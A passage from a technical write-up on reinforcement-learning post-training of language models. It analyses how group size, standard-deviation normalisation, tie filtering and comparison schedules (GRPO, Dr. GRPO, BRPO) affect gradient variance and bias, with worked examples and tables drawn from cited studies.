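| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 290.9 | 18.1 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507.3 | 23.5 |

The error also changes fairly little around the best group size on the mathematics datasets. With the GSM8K ratios, it is about 4% above the minimum for groups of eight and about 10% above for groups of 64, but 73% above for pairs. Making groups too large adds less error than making them too small by the same number. If the best size is 18, choosing nine adds about three times as much error as choosing 27.

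Group size matters more for base conversion, where the gradient varies so much between prompts that groups of 64 would have about five times the minimum error. A group size that works on one dataset can therefore waste most of the budget on another.

### Opponent noise in preference training

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues cover win rates. The derivation below is new, but it uses the same decomposition. For preferences, the group estimator averages h(y, y') = ½(s(y) − s(y'))K(y, y') over pairs. Fixing y and averaging over y' gives

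2h₁(y) = s(y)(P(y ≻ π) − 1/2) + E[s(y') K(y', y)].

The first term is the update that y would receive if we knew its true win rate against the policy. The second, which we call q(y), is the policy's expected self-play update when its opponent always writes y. The average of q(y) over y is g, but q(y) for a single y may be quite different from g, since answers that do well against one response may not do well against another.

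A scalar reward has no such term. If K(y', y) is proportional to r(y') − r(y), the r(y) part vanishes because scores average to zero, so q is the same for every opponent. The term is also absent if the policy has only two possible responses, because a preference between two responses can always be written as a difference in rewards.

A perfect critic would not remove this noise. For win rates, the correct prompt-level baseline is already known to be 1/2. Even if the critic also saw the opponent's response y and learned exactly how often the policy beats it, subtracting that number would leave the expected update at q(y), because the number doesn't depend on the scored response. The error q(y) − g comes from the random choice of opponent, and only sampling more opponents will average it out.

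The earlier three-response cycle, with a uniform policy, is the extreme case. Every response then has a true win rate of 1/2, so an estimator that used the true win rates would return zero every time. The group estimator doesn't, because a group might contain three copies of A and only one of B, which makes C look good and B look bad.

The next table compares the cycle with a Bradley–Terry example that has rewards of 0, 2 and 4. In both cases the policy is uniform and has a separate parameter for each response. The entries are variances multiplied by 1,000.

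| Source of noise | Cycle, G = 8 | Cycle, G = 64 | Bradley–Terry, G = 8 | Bradley–Terry, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which responses are scored | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.287 |
| Which opponents they meet | 2.50 | 0.313 | 0.24 | 0.030 |
| Remainder | 0.71 | 0.010 | 1.05 | 0.015 |
| Yes/no verdicts, if used | 1.90 | 0.026 | 0.90 | 0.013 |

Under Bradley–Terry, opponent noise adds only about 10% to the leading term, even though these reward gaps are large. It would add less with smaller gaps, because win probability is then nearly linear in the reward gap. If real preferences are mostly close to Bradley–Terry, opponent noise probably adds little variance when training language models.

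The opponent term can be negatively correlated with the first term for some parameters, which sometimes makes the total variance lower than it would be with exact win rates. The two terms are uncorrelated in both examples in the table.

If the judge's errors are independent across pairs, the noise from its yes/no verdicts averages out over the G(G − 1)/2 pairs in a group, and its contribution to the variance falls as 1/(G(G − 1)). Using a single verdict per pair is therefore a serious problem for groups of two but a small one for groups of 64.

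The formula for the best group size, G*, keeps its form, with new values for c₂ and c₃. Opponent noise is part of c₂, so it makes training noisier without changing G*. Verdict noise is part of c₃, so it increases G*. It raises G* − 1 by 36% in the Bradley–Terry example and nearly doubles it in the cycle example. These figures count only the compute used to sample responses. The number of comparisons also grows with group size, which favours smaller groups.

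### Shrinkage baselines and paired rollouts

With scalar rewards, small groups give poor baselines. In a group of two, the leave-one-out baseline is the other response's reward. A shrinkage baseline moves the leave-one-out baseline towards the average reward on other prompts. Neither the leave-one-out baseline nor this average depends on the response being scored, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

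Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and averages 50% over all questions. With two sampled answers per question, the leave-one-out baseline estimates the 0.6 with a mean squared error of 0.24, and the best mixture of that baseline with the overall average reduces the error to about 0.01. For a question the model answers correctly only 5% of the time, the best mixture reduces the error much less, from 0.048 to 0.038. This mixing is unnecessary when the reward is a win rate, because the baseline is already known.

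Paired rollouts are responses that the sampler draws together rather than independently. In the two-response example, a sampler that always returned one A and one B would never compare two copies of the same response. With exact preferences, its pairwise estimate would be 0.15 every time. Independent samples differ only half the time, so halving the paired estimate gives the correct gradient, 0.075, with no variance. For a real model, nobody knows the right correction factor, and leaving it out can bias the gradient.

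In a more practical version, two responses share an opening and differ afterwards. The shared tokens cancel in s(y) − s(y'), which removes their noise but also means the comparison provides no training signal for the opening.

### Group-size experiments with verifiable rewards

Most evidence on group size comes from experiments with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and returns a score such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. These rewards are scalar, so the experiments contain no opponent noise and cannot be used to measure its effect.

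Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step, split into groups of 4 to 128, and ran each setting five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint after the first. This is consistent with a fixed optimal group size, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained once per setting on MATH, a set of competition problems. The highest accuracy came from groups of 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step, and from groups of 128 with 4,096. But accuracy varied too erratically with group size to locate an optimum. With 1,024 responses per step, for example, groups of four scored 76.8%, groups of eight 74.9% and groups of 16 77.5%. Quadrupling the number of responses per step did not raise the best accuracy, which suggests that gradient noise was not what limited these runs.

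*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models, and its results are harder to reconcile with a universal optimal group size. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct training examples, but when computation was held fixed, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. The scaling law minimises the error of one gradient estimate and doesn't address how to divide a fixed total budget between taking more steps and making each step's gradient estimate more accurate.

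Gong and colleagues change the group size during training. At the start, at step 25 and then every 50 steps, their method samples a separate pilot batch, estimates c₁ and c₃, and picks a new size. Because c₁ is tiny compared with the noise in its estimate, an unbiased estimate can be negative, which makes the formula for G* meaningless, or slightly above zero, which gives a far too large group. Their "pessimistic" rule therefore penalises each candidate size for uncertainty in its estimated error. In tests of gradient accuracy, it beat two simpler rules in 27 of 30 settings.

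The effect on trained models is less clear. They trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over ten mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.8% |
| 8 | 43.7% |
| 16 | 44.2% |
| 32 | 41.4% |
| 64 | 44.5% |
| Adaptive | 45.1% |

The adaptive rule scored highest, but only 0.7 points above groups of 64. Chance could easily account for that lead, because groups of 32 scored about three points below both the next smaller and next larger sizes, a dip that no smooth trade-off would produce. The evidence from GSM8K and synthetic tasks is stronger. Gong and colleagues averaged five runs on these tasks, and the adaptive rule generally led throughout training. It added 7% to 10% to training time.

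Larger groups also help GRPO by reducing the number of groups with identical rewards, which produce no update. This benefit is unrelated to the accuracy of the baseline, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes most of GRPO's improvement with group size to it. The paper's own method, which uses relative rewards, worked about as well with small groups.

The problem is worst on hard prompts. If a model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, about 90% of response pairs have equal rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that GRPO with its original division by the standard deviation needs about 10 responses per group to come close to the large-group gradient when the success rate is 50%, and about 70 when it is 5%. A judge that must pick a winner never produces ties, so preference training should gain less from large groups than these experiments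 suggest.

### Groups of 2 against groups of 16

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of two responses per prompt, the smallest possible size, with groups of 16. It trained three models on two mathematics datasets with verifiable rewards. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16 with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

The headline figure slightly overstates how well pairs perform, because it includes what the models could do before training. The model DS-1.5B started at 65.1% on MATH-500. Training on the MATH dataset raised its score by 9.3 points with pairs and 10.9 with groups of 16, so pairs produced about 85% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. On the 2025 AIME, a hard math competition, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 tries was 46.8% with pairs and 56.4% with groups of 16.

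The GSM8K ratios imply that pairs have about 1.7 times the gradient error of groups of 16 at the same total number of responses, yet most of the accuracies in these experiments differ by only a point or two. In a longer run on MATH, the researchers replaced tied pairs with fresh samples, and pairs then overtook groups of 16 in less time.

Wu, Ma and colleagues' explanation for the reduction in variance is less convincing. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the average score of the correct responses minus the average score of the incorrect ones. They argue that this difference has low variance because the two kinds of response come from the same model and prompt, and are therefore correlated. Their theorem requires a positive correlation, but independently sampled responses to a fixed prompt have uncorrelated scores. The ordinary baseline argument already explains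 the reduction in variance.

The two group sizes in the experiment differ in noise and also give slightly different objectives. In a pair with different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of 1 and −1, so the division has no effect beyond a constant factor. In groups of 16, it changes how much weight each prompt receives.

### Batch size and the value of a critic

The oracle property concerns a critic that makes one prediction per prompt, so PPO's token-by-token critic can still beat a group baseline. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, using more than 1,200 training runs. The 96 runs on language models used verifiable rewards. They varied the total number of responses per update and usually kept GRPO's groups at 16, so the study mainly tests batch size rather than group size.

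PPO generally scored higher than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics training, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. For agents trained on long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all the methods finished within 0.6 points of one another with batches of 2,048.

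Wei and colleagues explain this with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, so it measures bias in direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single response's estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With B responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

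c / √(1 + ν/B).

A larger batch size B reduces the effect of the noise scale ν but can't raise the cosine above c. PPO's critic tends to lower both ν and c, which helps most when B is small. In a simulated running task with 200 actions per attempt, GRPO's noise scale was about 4,000. At that noise scale, the formula gives an unbiased estimator a cosine of 0.45 with 1,024 attempts and 0.97 with 65,536.

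Estimates are noisier for longer tasks, but Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of a single estimate grows at most linearly with the length of the task. This is because the scores of successive actions are uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to win rates, which also lie between 0 and 1.

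The critic's value also depends on how much computation training takes. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. For the same reasons, a critic might be the better choice for long preference-based tasks whose responses take a lot of computation to generate, though this study did not test that.

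### Training on all pairs

Standard DPO trains on one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, even when the dataset contains many more. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) introduces an All-Pairs loss, which averages the DPO loss over every pair of preferred and rejected responses. While the policy still matches the reference model, the direction of the update is the average score of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. GRPO's update has the same direction when rewards are binary.

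A loss that couples responses normally requires keeping the intermediate results for a whole group in memory. Leng and colleagues avoid this by running the model once without gradients to compute each response's weight, then training on the responses separately with those weights held fixed. The gradient is the same, and peak memory barely depends on group size.

In their offline experiments, a reward model scored responses from several models. For the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, the eight highest-scoring responses to each prompt became the preferred set and the eight lowest-scoring became the rejected set. The researchers then discarded the scores. The losses that used the whole group, including All-Pairs, consistently beat DPO trained on a single random pair. The online experiments used verifiable rewards. The model wrote its own responses to mathematics problems, and a program sorted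 them into correct and incorrect.

This supports using more of the responses that a dataset already contains. It doesn't show which group size is best at a fixed budget, because group training used 16 responses per prompt and ordinary DPO used two. Leng and colleagues also didn't test win rates within a group, since their losses ignored any ranking among the preferred responses or among the rejected ones. They found that group training could collapse without an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses.

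## Dividing by the group's standard deviation and discarding tied groups

Original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. This is convenient when reward scales differ between prompts. The division also changes the expected gradient, and when the rewards are win rates it can change the final policy, though Venkatraman and colleagues treat it as a stability detail.

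### A divisor that depends on the response

The baseline proof covers a quantity subtracted from the reward, whereas a divisor rescales the reward. If the divisor came from a separate set of responses, each prompt's expected update would keep its direction, and only the prompt's weight relative to other prompts would change. GRPO's divisor is computed partly from rᵢ, the reward of the response being scored, so even the direction can change. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives this dependence as a reason for not dividing its leave-one-out advantages. Fan corrected the mean baseline's bias with a constant, but that can't work here because the divisor differs from group to group.

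Suppose response A always earns a reward of 1, while B earns 10 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average reward (2 against 1), but in groups of two, GRPO favours A, which outscores B 80% of the time. In very large groups the divisor is nearly constant, and GRPO favours B.

### Pairwise preferences and standard-deviation units

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what GRPO optimises at both extremes of group size. In a pair, each reward lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the gap is 0.001 or 1,000. The expected update is

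E[s(y) sign(r(y) − r(y'))],

which is twice the self-play gradient for a judge that always picks the response with the higher reward. Someone who runs GRPO on reward-model scores with groups of two is already doing preference-based training. In the limit of large groups, GRPO instead maximises the policy's gain in average reward, measured in standard deviations of the old policy's rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun also found that GRPO's penalty has the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), rather than that of the usual KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). For each sampled response, GRPO adds β(u − log u − 1) to the loss, where u = π_ref(y)/π(y). The average of u − log u − 1 over the policy's own responses equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). But training differentiates it with the samples held fixed, which gives (1 − u) s(y) for each response, where s(y) is the score. Scores average to zero over the policy's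 responses, so the average gradient is −Σ π_ref(y) s(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Training can then stop only where

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

with A(y) the average advantage of y in groups drawn from π. The usual penalty would give π_ref(y) exp(A(y)/β), up to normalisation. The reverse divergence penalises a policy heavily for abandoning responses that the reference model writes. With β = 0.04, groups of two and a reference model that writes two responses equally often, a response that always wins ends at 98.0%. The usual penalty would let it reach almost exactly 100%. Even so, 0.04 is a weak penalty: if the reference model wrote the winner only 1% of the time, GRPO would still raise it to 96%.

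The division weakens the penalty further when rewards are close together. GRPO divides the rewards but not the penalty, which in large groups is equivalent to using undivided rewards with a penalty coefficient of βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As the policy settles on one kind of response, σ falls and so does the effective penalty.

### The arcsine objective for right-or-wrong rewards

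When rewards are 1 or 0, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected update. If a response is correct with probability p, the average score is ∇p/p among correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) among incorrect ones. Any advantages computed from the rewards alone therefore move the policy along ∇p on average, and their formula determines only the step size.

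If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each correct response gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each incorrect one −√(k/(G − k)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the update is then exactly

(√(k(G − k))/G) (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average scores of the correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, the coefficient is k(G − k)/G², the square of this one. In a group of eight, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. An evenly split group has 1.5 times the coefficient of a group with one success under GRPO, and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO.

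In large groups the expected update approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, an objective derived in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). A one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy therefore counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate as on one at 50%, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a question-level difficulty bias. For finite groups, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still optimises an increasing function of p, so solving every prompt remains the optimum.

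A group produces no update if its responses are all correct or all incorrect. The probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

which for groups of eight is 66% at a success rate of 5% and under 1% at 50%. *Three Operations on One Number* applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. It predicts no signal from 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either always or never in 64 attempts, and for these a larger group is little help.

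Tied groups contribute no gradient, which offsets much of the extra weight that the division puts on very easy and very hard prompts. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similarly mild effect in real GRPO runs with groups of eight. Among groups with mixed outcomes, the average multiplier 1/σ was 2.84 for prompts the model failed to learn and 2.43 for easy ones.

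### Does the division help?

The best theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation, σ, is in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where an objective curves less. Ge and colleagues prove that, near the current policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to σ, so dividing by σ gives each prompt a suitable step size. Their convergence bound for GRPO is better than the one for REINFORCE without the division when the average σ over prompts and training steps is below 0.4 (σ can never exceed 0.5). The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy and prompts that do not interfere with one another.

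In their experiments, dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, when σ varied most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference between dividing by σ and the alternatives.

The evidence for removing the standard deviation isn't strong either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers much shorter, while reward followed a similar trend to GRPO's. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, which probably explains the shorter answers, because that division had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested the standard deviation separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing it raised the scores for faithfully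 expressed uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

In the Big-Math simulation, by contrast, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it only to 88%. Part of that gap may come from step size, since removing the division by the standard deviation at least halves every update unless the learning rate is raised to compensate. For right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between the two methods seems to matter less than the attention it has received suggests.

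### Near-ties between win rates

A better reason to drop the division for win rates is that a small σ may mean only that the judge can barely tell the responses apart. In a group of mathematics answers, a small σ means that nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong.

A second group has the same ranking as the earlier group of four, but every preference is 20 times closer to even, so A beats B 51% of the time instead of 70%. The judge reports probabilities.

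| Response | Win rate, clear preferences | Advantage | Win rate, near-ties | Advantage | Advantage after division, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.515 | 0.015 | 1.52 |
| B | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.400 | −0.100 | 0.495 | −0.005 | −0.51 |
| D | 0.267 | −0.233 | 0.488 | −0.012 | −1.18 |

The groups' standard deviations are 0.197 and 0.0099, and dividing by them removes the 20-fold difference. For example, if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, that preference now produces full-sized updates whenever the responses are otherwise equal.

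Dividing by the standard deviation causes less trouble when the judge only names winners, because chance already spreads the win rates apart and the division amplifies their differences less. The contrast is large in groups of two. The next table shows how often the final policy writes the better of two responses, with GRPO's own penalty (β = 0.04) and a reference model that writes both equally often.

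| Judge's preference | No division | Division, judge names a winner | Division, judge reports a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 93.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% |

When the judge names a winner, the two win rates are always 1 and 0, so dividing by the standard deviation only doubles the advantages, which has the same effect as halving β. If the judge instead reports a probability, the division turns any preference above 50% into a certain win, so the policy optimises majority preferences instead of average ones.

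Dividing by the standard deviation can move the equilibrium even without a penalty. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the judge reports these win probabilities, the division makes all three wins count the same in groups of two, and the equilibrium becomes uniform. A policy that always produces A would beat that uniform policy 60% of the time. A judge that names only a winner gives less information but leads to the von Neumann winner here.

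Larger groups distort the direction less, because the divisor varies less from group to group, but near an equilibrium the division amplifies their sampling error. At the uniform equilibrium of the symmetric cycle with 80% preferences, uneven sampling of opponents still moves the measured win rates in groups of 64 about 0.03 away from 1/2. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these errors roughly 30-fold, so the updates stay large even though the policy is already at the equilibrium.

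Dr. GRPO avoids all of these problems. When the rewards are win rates from a fully compared group, it is the same as the group estimator, so its expected update is again the self-play gradient. Multiplying all advantages by the same constant can make the steps larger while preserving the difference between a near-tie and a clear win.

### Bias in groups with mixed outcomes

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a different problem, which appears even without the division. They study only groups with mixed outcomes. The average group mean in these groups is

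(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G),

which is above p for hard prompts and below p for easy ones. For a prompt with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, it is 17.6%. They conclude that GRPO gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit.

This seems to contradict the proof that leave-one-out estimates are unbiased. The table shows average advantages for the same prompt, where the true advantage is the reward minus 0.1.

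| Response | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Incorrect | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.192 | −0.100 |

Correct responses get too little credit almost entirely because of the factor (G − 1)/G, which is harmless and which leave-one-out removes. Incorrect responses get too large a penalty in mixed groups, because at least one of the other responses must be correct. Their penalty is zero in all-wrong groups, and the average over both kinds of group is exactly −0.100. Yang and colleagues agree that the bias disappears when all groups count.

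Whether discarding tied groups biases training therefore depends on what replaces them. If they contribute zero, nothing changes. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, draws extra prompts and keeps those with mixed outcomes. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses this method to train models that write database queries, drawing 12 times as many candidate prompts as it needs. A hard prompt is then kept less often but produces a larger average update when it is. These effects cancel, so the relative weights of prompts stay the same and only the overall step grows. Resampling the same prompt until its outcomes are mixed would change the weights. With groups of eight, it would triple the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate and barely change the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

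When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, small groups give rare successes less credit than large ones. At a 10% success rate, a correct response gets an average advantage of about 2.1 in groups of eight, against 3 in the large-group limit. But training in that limit optimizes the arcsine objective, which already gives hard prompts more weight than plain accuracy would.

### The proposed correction

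Yang and colleagues' remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall accuracy. It multiplies each advantage by λ exp(±|p̂ − C|), where p̂ is the group's success rate and λ is a constant. The sign is positive when the answer is correct and the prompt looks harder than average, or when the answer is wrong and the prompt looks easier. Otherwise it is negative.

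On Qwen3-4B-Base, HA-DW raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. The improvement on each benchmark was statistically significant over five runs. HA-DW also raised the average for all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW gave only 47.0%. With the number of generated tokens held equal, HA-DW still led by 1.5 points.

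These gains look real, but they are weak evidence that correcting bias produced them. HA-DW computes its advantages from right-or-wrong rewards, so it can change only the noise and, on average, how much each prompt counts. It may work simply because extra weight on hard prompts helps. The average also rose from 47.4% at λ = 1 to 48.7% at λ = 1.3, although a uniform multiplier cannot correct an error that depends on difficulty. The method also relies on accurate rewards. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards of some hard prompts, its lead shrank to 0.6 points.

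### Filtering groups of win rates

Yang and colleagues extend their result to continuous rewards, where selecting groups biases the average advantage whenever it changes the expected group mean. Win rates in a fully compared group always average 1/2, so no selection rule can cause this bias. p̂ is therefore 1/2 for every prompt, and HA-DW cannot use it to adjust for prompt difficulty.

The formula p^G + (1 − p)^G doesn't apply to win rates, and exact ties are rare. If the judge names a winner for every pair, a group of even size can never tie, because each response would have to win half of an odd number of comparisons. Three responses tie only when the verdicts form a cycle, which happens a quarter of the time if the judge is guessing. If the judge reports probabilities, near-ties almost never have a standard deviation of exactly zero. They would pass a filter like the one in *ReToolSQL*,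 which keeps any group with a standard deviation of at least 0.000001, and dividing by the standard deviation would then inflate the small differences between their win rates.

A stricter filter that also discards near-ties changes the objective. In the cycle where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, suppose training uses pairs and discards any comparison closer than 70–30. Only comparisons between A and B remain, so training keeps raising A's probability even though C usually beats A. It is better to keep near-ties in the batch and not divide their small advantages by the group's standard deviation.

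## Which pairs to compare when judging is costly

The group estimator compares every pair of responses, so a group of G needs G(G − 1)/2 judgements, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. Scoring responses one at a time takes only 8 or 16. When the judge is a large language model that writes a critique before it decides, judging every pair can easily take more compute than generating the responses.

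Skipping pairs adds noise but no bias if the pairs are chosen independently of the responses. Each comparison then involves two independent samples from the policy, so ½(s(y) − s(y'))K(y, y') still has mean g, the self-play gradient, and so does the average over any subset of pairs. If the choice of pairs depends on earlier judgments, a response's opponents are no longer random samples from the policy, and the estimate can be biased.

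### One shared opponent

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) to train models for creative writing. For each prompt, BRPO randomly picks one response from the group as the reference. The judge compares each of the other responses with it, which takes 7 comparisons for a group of 8 and 15 for a group of 16. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and any other response gets −1.

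Apart from a factor of two and the treatment of ties, this is the estimator

(1/(G − 1)) Σ_{i≠ref} s(yᵢ) K(yᵢ, y_ref).

Each term is a one-sided estimate with mean g, so the average is unbiased too. But all the terms share an opponent. Once y_ref is fixed, each has mean q(y_ref), the expected update against an opponent that always writes y_ref. Adding responses brings the estimate closer to q(y_ref), which may be far from g. The variance is therefore

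Var(q(y_ref)) + V/(G − 1),

where V is the average variance of a single term once the reference is fixed. The first part does not shrink as G grows. In a full round robin, the corresponding noise is Var(q)/G.

The next table compares four schedules on the two earlier three-response examples, the symmetric cycle and the Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 2 and 4. The policy is uniform, the judge reports exact probabilities, and the entries are variances multiplied by 1,000. In the ring schedule, the judge compares each response only with its two neighbours, in an order fixed before sampling.

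| Schedule | Comparisons | Cycle, G = 8 | Cycle, G = 64 | Bradley–Terry, G = 8 | Bradley–Terry, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | G/2 | 7.5 | 0.94 | 9.9 | 1.24 |
| Ring | G | 5.0 | 0.63 | 6.2 | 0.78 |
| Shared opponent | G − 1 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 10.1 | 2.84 |
| Full round robin | G(G − 1)/2 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 3.6 | 0.33 |

In groups of eight, seven comparisons with a shared opponent do no better than four comparisons between separate pairs. The ring uses one more comparison than the shared-opponent design and has lower variance in every column.

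These tiny examples probably exaggerate the floor. In a language model, the score of one long response is a large and mostly random vector, whereas q averages such vectors over the whole policy, so V is likely to be much larger than Var(q) for groups of 8 or 16. Each prompt also has its own reference, so the floor falls as a training step covers more prompts. The more practical drawback is that each response's reward depends on one verdict, so a mediocre response compared with a weak reference gets the same advantage as an excellent one.

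### Baselines, ties and filtering in BRPO

Jia and colleagues argue that BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages average to zero. Without ties, they do so over many groups, but a strong reference can still give nearly every response in one group −1, and a baseline would help with this. Once the reference is fixed, each reward depends only on the response being scored, so the leave-one-out mean over the non-reference responses is an unbiased baseline here, unlike in a round robin. In the Bradley–Terry example with groups of eight, this baseline would lower the variance from 10.1 to 6.3. In the cycle, where no reference is stronger than another, it would raise the variance slightly, from 22.9 to 24.3.

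A shared opponent also avoids the earlier problem with mixed rewards. Subtracting the mean of the non-reference rewards applies the same scaling factor to the preference term, the KL penalty and any other term that depends on a single response, so their relative weights stay as intended.

BRPO discards lopsided groups. With groups of 16, it drops a prompt when at least 13 of the advantages have the same sign. This removes some noise but also changes the objective, because responses that beat or lose to almost all the others rarely count as opponents.

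Scoring a tie as −1 changes the objective as well. Let D(y, y') be half the difference between y's probabilities of winning and losing, and T(y, y') the probability of a tie. The expected update is

2E[s(y) D(y, y')] − E[s(y) T(y, y')].

The first term is twice the self-play gradient. Since T is symmetric, the second term is −1/2 times the gradient of the probability that two samples tie. BRPO therefore contains a small, apparently unintended bonus for writing responses that the judge can tell apart. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a response with inconsistent verdicts should get 0 or −1. Giving it 0 would remove the second term.

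The reference has to come from the current group. Jia and colleagues considered keeping a good response from an earlier step, but the policy would soon surpass it. Using the best response in the current group would keep the reference up to date but would bias the estimate, because the choice of reference would depend on the other responses.

### Results with a shared opponent

Jia and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter models, one straight from pretraining and one they had already fine-tuned. They compared BRPO with GRPO using a scalar reward model. They tested the models on the public benchmark WritingBench and on an in-house test scored by a separate reward model that tracked human ratings.

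| Training | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model, scalar reward with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model, comparisons with BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward with GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model, comparisons with BRPO | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score was producing largely gibberish, so the scores in that column are not very reliable. Human raters compared the two trained versions of the fine-tuned model on 166 prompts. They preferred BRPO's response on 28 prompts and the scalar version's on 18, and judged the other 120 equal, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence for BRPO is stronger when training starts from the base model, where the scalar version also appended self-justifications about seven times as long.

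These results don't isolate the effect of using one opponent, because the judge and the algorithm changed together. There was also no round-robin run to measure what the skipped comparisons would have added.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, again compares responses with a shared reference response. For each pair, the judge first lists how the response differs from the reference and writes weighted criteria. It then gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these verdicts, plus or minus a fixed amount for each requirement a program can check, such as a word limit. This graded reward distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one, which BRPO's rewards of 1 and −1 cannot do.

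Replacing a scalar reward model with this system raised the average score over five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. A version that used the same principles but scored each response separately reached 69.4. Most of the gain over the scalar model came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench fell by a point.

Even with a shared opponent and 128 GPUs serving the judge, judging took 45% of each 48-minute training step in the *Open Rubric System* run, more than any other part. Generating responses took 33%. A round robin would have multiplied the number of comparisons by G/2.

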